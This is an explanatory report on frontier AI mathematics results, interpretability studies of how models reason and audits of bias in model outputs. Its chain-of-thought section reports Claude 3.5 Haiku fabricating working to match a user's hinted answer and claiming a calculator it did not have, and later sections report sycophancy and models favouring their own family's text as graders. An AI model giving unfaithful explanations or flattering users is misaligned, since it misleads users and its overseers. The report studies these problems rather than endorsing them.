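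A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

None of the models could have memorised a solution, because their training data ended before anyone had found one. But they could borrow methods from the offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers provided in the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

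Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, and it solved each of three others at least once. Solving these five problems took over $220,000 of computing, and 172 attempts on other problems failed. The repeated successes make luck an unlikely explanation for the original two solutions, but the failures show that solving one hard problem is a poor guide to whether a model will solve another.

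The requirement to use Lean probably makes the scores too low. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, counting everyone's work. Many of these came from one release by OpenAI.

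### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

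OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until they can repeat the work with the model. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, and it released reasoning summaries for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

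OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

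Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean versions. Three withdrawals out of 722 is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, because it counts only the errors found so far.

Other mathematicians have started to use the results. One of the manuscripts, *The Euclidean plane is not five-colorable*, claims that five colours aren't enough to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) uses a theorem and a method from that manuscript to answer a related question.

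Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. They include a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released that proof but held back a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct. For now, the second result is only a claim.

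A few lucky finds can't adequately explain results this numerous and varied. But the results don't show how well the model does on problems that people choose independently. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, it may have favoured questions that known methods could answer.

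### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A system solving mathematics problems has a huge literature to draw on. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments that it must explore to learn how they work. The benchmark also compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people need.

People can solve all the environments. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each situation, carries out its actions and manages what the model can see of earlier steps.

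OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher score, 99.9%. OpenAI says in a footnote that its own harness changes two settings to better match real use, and that the changes don't specifically target the test. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. OpenAI's table puts 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so the difference is partly due to the harness.

The higher-scoring harness uses OpenAI's methods for managing what the model sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software must shorten or drop earlier material. OpenAI describes the same problem in Codex, where each summary may lose the reason an earlier fix failed. Even someone who reasons well would do badly in a maze if they couldn't remember which doors were locked.

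The model was the same, so the 37-percentage-point gap comes from the software. It suggests that Astra could often solve an environment but lost track of what it had learned. A customer who runs the model with different software shouldn't expect the higher score.

Even a score of 62.7% is hard to explain as recall of stored answers if the environments are new. But ARC-AGI-3 is more like mathematics than it first appears, because developers can build similar environments for practice and a program can check whether the model has completed a level.

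### What happens where no program can check the answer?

Kambhampati accepts that the mathematical results are real. His working hypothesis is that models do approximate retrieval, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model writing a chain of thought is like a person mumbling to jog their memory. The extra words make the model more likely to produce text in the form of a solution, whether or not they describe how it gets there.

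The second half of his explanation is about training, where developers can automatically reward correct mathematics and code. In his view, the model learns what successful steps look like and combines them, and checking removes the failures, so the model doesn't need to learn a general procedure for reasoning.

Kambhampati's hypothesis fits both the failures and the successes of language models, but this flexibility is also a weakness. If "approximate" covers any new combination of old ideas, no solution to an open problem could count as evidence against the hypothesis. To make it testable, Kambhampati would need to say in advance which problems differ too much from the training data for a model to solve.

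Bubeck rejects this explanation. He says that the unit distance model worked through the problem in its own chain of thought, without Lean to check its steps. This answers the suggestion that the model relied on outside software, but not Kambhampati's point about training, because a model can benefit from checked examples in training and then work without a checker.

In medicine, law or strategy, no program can determine whether an answer is good. If Kambhampati is right, progress in these fields should be slower and less even, and models should produce convincing arguments that fail in unusual cases. If Bubeck is right, much of the skill should carry over to these fields. OpenAI also predicts this, arguing that the ability to hold a complicated argument together should also help in biology, engineering and medicine.

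OpenAI's own scores give weak support to Kambhampati. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, while the score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test that another model grades, rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. But the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, also rose by little more than a point, even though a program can check code. The tests differ in too many other ways for these gains to settle the matter.

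A better test would give the same model new cases in both kinds of field and have experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The marking would have to be thorough, because Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. In mathematics someone can eventually find a sign error, but a firm may not learn that a model misread what an ambiguous lease requires until the tenant goes to court.

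## What happens inside a model when it works through a problem?

Kambhampati and Bubeck disagree about what a model does while it writes its chain of thought. Test scores can't settle the disagreement, but anyone who has a model's weights can look more directly by recording every number the network computes as it produces an answer. They can also change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

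### How researchers trace a computation

In each layer of a transformer, artificial neurons process the information that attention has brought to each position in the text. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a researcher learns little from seeing that it is active.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of units called features. Only a small fraction of these are active at any point in the text, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones and remove the weakest connections. The result is a diagram of the main steps from the prompt to the next token.

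However, the diagram describes the substitute, an imperfect copy of the original model. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues correct for the mismatch on each prompt they study, but the corrections can't be interpreted. Two networks can also produce the same output through different computations. The researchers therefore treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They suppress or boost a group of features, then check whether later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

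### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two hops, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

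In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features hardly changed, but the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

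Changing the state changed the capital the model gave, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain. The model was using the state as an intermediate step, even though the state wasn't named in the text. But the diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was contributing to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes operating in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

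The researchers also gave the model a textbook medical case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, and its features for pre-eclampsia were active although the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. In another case, which pointed to heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

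The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it can't explain why attention retrieves one piece of information rather than another. The examples show that this model sometimes computes intermediate steps it doesn't write out, but they don't show how often it does this or whether newer models do the same.

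### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the sum again within this longer exchange and found the same two routes as before.

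The model's explanation describes a valid way to add, so a reader would find nothing wrong with it, but the model got 95 a different way. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and to do them as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method.

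The route for the last digits relies on a memorised table, which the model also uses in text that contains no sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" became active in tables of astronomical measurements, for example. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The numbering counted from 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Using a memorised table sounds like pattern matching, but the model could apply this one in very different settings, which makes it awkward to treat memory and rules as opposites.

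### Explanations that leave out a hint

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation behind the answer. To test this, they can add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer moves towards the hint, a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models relied on hints without mentioning them.

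Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply the result by 5. The prompt also mentioned that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the researchers' trace of its computation, it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to arrive at the new one.

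When the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the written working matched the traced computation, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A chain of thought can therefore be accurate, but in these examples it was inaccurate when the problem was too hard for the model, which is when a user would most want to rely on it. Three artificial examples can't establish a general pattern, though.

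### Right answers with invalid working

Reading a chain of thought for mistakes is slow, and people often disagree about what counts as one. Kambhampati's group therefore studies small models on artificial problems, where a program can check every line. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had solved each maze.

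A* gives each cell a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell with g = 5 and h = 7 scores 12. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next, so a program can check whether a written record of the search follows the rules.

Models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record but still gave a correct path. The researchers also trained models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to its maze. These models did about as well overall and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths without consistently making the records more valid. Kambhampati and his co-authors argue in *Position* that there was little reason to expect more valid records, because this training rewards outputs that end in a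 correct solution. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, told Quanta Magazine that he also doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought.

The group's later work gives a more qualified picture. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school maths problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. A model trained on examples with correct working answered 58.0% of the longest problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid working.

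More than half of the invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because some step used the wrong quantity. For example, a step might add the number of animals where it should add the number of organs. If both numbers are 21, the total is still right, and a reader who checks only the sums will miss the mistake.

The researchers then damaged the working in the training examples and measured how many answers the models still got right:

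| Working in the training examples | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 17.4% |

With 10% of the working scrambled, the model did as well as with correct working, although none of its own solutions were valid. But working taken from a different problem helped much less than it had in the mazes. The 81.7% accuracy came mostly from short problems, and accuracy was only about 20% on problems with 15 operations. Always answering 0 would score about 15%. So the content of the working seems to matter once a problem is long enough, at least in this kind of mathematics.

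Puduppully and colleagues point out that invalid working doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They also didn't measure whether the working was faithful. Valid working can be unfaithful, as when a model says it carried the 1 to add 36 and 59 but computed the sum another way.

### Steps that change nothing

In a 2024 experiment described by Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots record no intermediate results, so they presumably helped by giving the model more computation before it answered. William Merrill, one of the researchers, concludes, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The experiment doesn't show that commercial models usually work this way.

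Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary chains of thought from newer models with public weights. To find out whether a step matters, they slightly changed the numbers in it and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

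score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.900 to 0.898 in the first case and from 0.400 to 0.394 in the second. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.002 + 0.006) / 2 = 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the chain of thought for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

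In some of the decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers altered earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. A sentence such as "let me verify this" is therefore poor evidence that any verification affected the result.

"Decorative" may be too strong a word for some of these steps. Changing a step may make little difference if the chain of thought repeats the same result elsewhere, or if the model notices the altered number and corrects it. Still, the researchers could delete the lowest-scoring half of the steps with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that most of those steps were unnecessary. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly made the answers worse, so the answers did depend on some of the text. The necessary and unnecessary steps are mixed throughout, and a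 reader can't tell them apart by looking.

### How far do small models stand in for large ones?

In 2025 another team at Arizona State University called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage". The team trained a model from scratch on simple letter puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. One rule shifts every letter by 13 places, so A becomes N. Another moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes EAPPL.

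The model did well on puzzles like those in its training data and failed on others. When trained on one rule, it couldn't apply another. When trained only on four-letter words, it failed on words of three or five letters, and added or removed characters to keep the usual number of steps. Stray symbols in front of a word also disrupted the model. The researchers concluded that LLMs simulate text that looks like reasoning.

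One objection is that this model had no chance to learn anything more general. A person who had only seen letters shifted by 13 places wouldn't guess the second rule either. Commercial LLMs are trained on a vast range of puzzles, and nobody outside the companies can say for certain which new ones fall outside the training data. The team also reported that a commercial Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's reporter tried the question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both got it right. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest products.

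Valmeekam and colleagues defend the use of small models by arguing that large ones are nearly impossible to check. A large model's working can run to dozens of pages of ambiguous prose, and outsiders can't compare it with the training data. This defence is good for some purposes, since one counterexample from a small model is enough to refute the claim that a correct answer guarantees valid working. But small models can't show how often the problem occurs in large ones, so the 31.6% figure isn't an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or any other commercial model.

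### Step by step, or by resemblance?

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that training on next-token prediction can produce general procedures if the training text has the right structure, although the "mirage" results might suggest otherwise. The paper treats pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as two ends of a spectrum. The important factor is how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. A model that needs only the last few tokens can learn a limited number of local steps and combine them in new ways, while one that needs all the preceding text has to rely on overall resemblance to its training examples.

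The researchers represent the local steps with a de Bruijn graph. Each point on the graph is a run of c tokens. Each arrow leads to the next run by adding a new token and dropping the oldest, so a chain of thought is a path along the arrows.

A road map shows why this makes learning easier. Suppose 11 towns lie in a row, with two roads between each town and the next. That makes 20 roads but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes from the first town to the last. A driver who knows all 20 roads can follow routes they have never driven. For graphs of this general kind, with arrows in place of roads, Nadgir and colleagues prove that covering 95% of the routes takes, on average, at most 20 times as many random examples as there are arrows. In their experiments, small transformers learned more than 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

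The researchers then trained a small version of Qwen2.5 to solve equations with different kinds of written working. For 3x + 5 = 20, one kind would read "subtract 5 from both sides; the equation is now 3x = 15; divide both sides by 3". Another would list only the two operations. Models that wrote out the equation after every operation answered 97.3% of problems correctly. Models that listed only the operations answered 58.7% correctly, barely more than the 56.4% for models that wrote no working.

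The longer working was also more trustworthy. When models wrote out every equation, none of their correct answers came with incorrect steps, compared with 16.6% when they listed only the operations. But if the researchers kept inserting random operations into the working, the models that wrote out every equation tended to carry their mistakes forward and ended up less accurate than those that listed only the operations.

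Similar results on questions about stories show that the benefit doesn't come just from writing more. Models that kept track of each character's beliefs and each object's position scored 86.6%, compared with 43.8% for models that retold the story at roughly the same length. The content of the extra text made a large difference on this task, so the filler dots may be a special case.

There is some evidence that larger models also rely mainly on their recent text. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B access to only the question and their most recent tokens, in a window about a tenth as long as the average chain of thought. The models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on school maths and 80% on harder problems. When Qwen3-14B was given a random selection of earlier tokens instead, it got almost none of the maths problems right. Its recent text evidently contained what it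 needed to continue, though this doesn't show that each step followed logically from the last.

### Pattern matching in people

People can be swayed by irrelevant details when they reason, though the debate often assumes that they use abstract rules and that a system swayed by such details must be doing something else. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption on 142 people and 46 LLMs, using short everyday scenarios. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting that is north of Ali, but people did better on questions about distant places than on those about nearby objects.

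People answered 71% of the questions correctly, and LLMs tended to do worse on the same kinds of question that people did. In one scenario, a drink or a dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants say whether the food gets warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", which the researchers counted as correct, but fewer than 1% chose it when the item was stew.

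To look for the cause inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the units that carry out attention. They changed each prompt in two ways, one that alters the right answer (replacing "north" with "south") and one that doesn't (replacing "painting" with "mountain"). They then copied each head's activity from the changed prompt into the original to see what affected the output. The models had heads sensitive to the abstract relation and heads sensitive to the particular content. Switching off the content-sensitive heads greatly reduced the models' agreement with people, whereas switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

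Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and LLMs. They argue that if sensitivity to content proved that LLMs don't reason, it would prove the same about people. This is a good answer to critics who treat any error caused by that sensitivity as proof that LLMs don't reason. The study's evidence about people is less direct, because the researchers could switch off parts of a model but not parts of a brain.

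Some of the human "errors" may also be reasonable readings of the question. Readers of a story that mentions a stew and a stove may assume that the stew will be heated, just as they may assume that nobody will buy burnt rolls. The researchers found that people often repeated their mistakes and defended them. This rules out careless guessing, but people would also do this if they had understood the story differently.

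The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, partly because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect these models' internal workings and don't claim to know whether the models use more abstract rules.

### Why an explanation can't replace a check

These experiments make it hard to give a single answer to whether LLMs reason or match patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku both worked out an intermediate step and used a shortcut on the same question. The Qwen2.5 models started from the same network and moved towards one method or the other depending on how their training examples were written. It makes more sense to ask which method a model uses on a particular kind of task, but so far researchers can answer that only for small models and selected prompts.

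The evidence about models' explanations is easier to act on. A model can give a valid explanation of a method it didn't use, invent a step to reach the user's preferred answer, or reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Customers may not see a model's original reasoning text, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine.

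An explanation can still be useful if it gives the reader something to verify. The unit distance proof, for example, contained every step needed to support its conclusion. Most explanations are less complete. If a model's answer is that a lease requires 60 days' notice because of clause 14, a reviewer knows where to look but still has to read the clause. The reviewer also has to check for amendments to it, since an explanation that omits one may sound just as convincing.

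## How strong is bias in model outputs, and is it inherent?

A reviewer can check a model's summary of a lease against the lease, but usually has no such document to check a model's score for a job applicant against. A score of 78 may look reasonable even if the same résumé would have scored 85 under another name.

LLMs can show social bias or political slant, agree too readily with the user (sycophancy), or favour their own text (self-preference). Some of these biases have shrunk since 2023 while others have grown, so the general claim that LLMs are biased isn't very informative.

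### Where the biases come from

Models can learn social bias from their training data. In the United States, for example, doctors have long given minority patients less pain treatment than white patients, and a model trained on medical text could reproduce that disparity. Developers can also introduce bias when they filter the data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

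Human ratings are another source of bias. Developers often train a separate "reward model" to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its scores to train the LLM. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored text in African American English below matching text in mainstream white American English. The reward models were also 4% less accurate, on average, at predicting human preferences for text in African American English, so the raters' own tastes probably don't explain the whole difference.

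Political slant can arise in a similar way, even from ratings that have little to do with politics. Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, a blog post, describes the 2024 TwinViews study, which used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Reward models trained to prefer true statements gave the left-leaning ones higher scores, and the difference remained after the researchers removed explicitly political examples. The researchers don't claim that truthfulness itself causes the slant.

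Bias can also depend on the prompt. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates for things like promotions and loans. Most models tended to prefer whichever candidate the prompt listed first.

### Changing only the name

The standard way to measure social bias is a paired test. Researchers take one case, change only a name, a dialect or a demographic detail, and compare the outputs. Economists developed the method to study employers by sending them fictitious applications that were identical except for the name.

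*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles for real entry-level jobs in the United States. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it chose only the white applicant, and in 443 only the Black applicant. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or about 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which assumes that each of the 1,396 split decisions was equally likely to go either way:

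χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so a result of 186 is almost certainly not luck.

Human employers show a similar gap. In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, Kline, Rose and Walters found a difference of 1.6 points in favour of white names. GPT-3.5-turbo looks slightly worse than people by this measure, but the comparison is rough because the size of the gap depends partly on how many applicants get an interview.

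None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Four showed no significant difference and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by the most, at 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

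Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias in the data and then brought the models' outputs closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, and its clearest example of a return to neutrality comes from a single company. The models also gave one-word answers without a chain of thought, and other formats can produce different results. Rozado describes a study in which models favoured women when choosing between two candidates but treated men and women almost equally when rating résumés one at a time.

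Many individual decisions can also change even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total), although its average gap was only 3 points. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description. But one model, Nemotron, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's name.

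### Medical recommendations

In a 2025 study, Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic details. They collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified the differences.

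*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found much less bias in newer models. It tested 17 models on six short cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. Each patient appeared as both a man and a woman of each of four races, and the prompt either stated these details or suggested them through a name. In the larger of the study's two parts, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings for all groups were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale.

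The results for opioids are less reassuring. In the smaller part of the study, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. They cite a study of human care in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid in an emergency department. This part of the study could miss an 11-point gap like that in a model, so it doesn't show that models are fairer than people.

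The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Omar and colleagues varied characteristics such as income, housing and sexuality, while Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, on a much narrower task. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which models wrongly changed a patient's priority because of homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not because of race. This may be because developers have worked hardest to reduce bias on the characteristics that auditors test most often.

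Paired tests can also exaggerate bias, because models sometimes change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. In one experiment that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical agent changed its answer in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% when the decision involved caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, found that changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Instability could account for most of the 9.9%, but the 43.8% is harder to explain that way.

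A hospital's choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race. In the pain study, one set-up gave the white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of its responses, while another did so in 93%.

### Dialect and other indirect tests

A model trained to be careful when a prompt mentions race may behave differently when it has to infer race. Hofmann and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. In African American English, "she be studying late" means roughly "she usually studies late". *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that, in this study, the models made comparatively positive statements about African Americans when the prompt named the group, but negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was larger in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human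 feedback, than in older models. That training seems to have improved what the models said about race more than how they judged people.

The models may have reacted to informal language rather than race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, partly address this objection by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to a test of judgements about housing. They found bias related to both race and the prestige of the language variety. This bias may not appear in the text a model writes, so an auditor who reads only that text can miss it.

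Some models that pass direct tests of bias still show bias when they can answer freely. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, tested open models compressed to run on cheaper hardware. They still chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but roughly one in four of their answers to open-ended questions contained a stereotype. One question was about student and middle-aged tenants who were behind on rent. Another model judged the answers, and the estimated effect of stronger compression depended on which model Ferrara used as the judge.

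Other indirect tests are harder to interpret. Researchers at Rutgers University asked five reasoning models to match men's and women's names with words about careers or family. All but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more intermediate text when the pairing went against a stereotype, according to Ракурс's *Деякі ШІ-боти все ще мислять стереотипами*, a Ukrainian news report. This suggests that those four models had learned the stereotype, but not that they would use it to reject an applicant. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) found that six models estimated stereotypes about some groups to be more widespread than stereotypes about others, but those estimates could accurately describe what people believe.

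### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a natural result of training models to produce answers that people like. Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-5, with human advice. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize and more likely to double down*.

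In experiments with 2,405 people, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. Participants still rated these answers as better and trusted the models more. If developers train on such ratings, they reward the model for flattery.

Reward models can also favour a false answer because the user suggested it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on exam questions for which they had preferred the correct answer. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it in 22% to 55% of cases on a general knowledge exam. LLMs make similar mistakes. Garattoni reports in *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes* that when researchers in Zurich inserted small errors into 504 mathematics problems, GPT-5 accepted the error in 29% of tests and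 DeepSeek 3.1 in 70%.

A model might give each user answers that suit their party. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a test at Princeton with 167 users' own ChatGPT accounts. Each user asked the same questions about the US midterm elections twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. In the preliminary results, answers were 0.08 standard deviations closer to the user's party with memory on, a difference that chance could explain. Two LLMs rated the slant of the answers. They could be biased themselves, but a constant bias would affect the ratings with and without memory equally.

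### Do models prefer their own text?

Companies increasingly use LLMs to grade text, including text from the same model. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded conversations about customer complaints, and each graded models from its own family most generously. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three.

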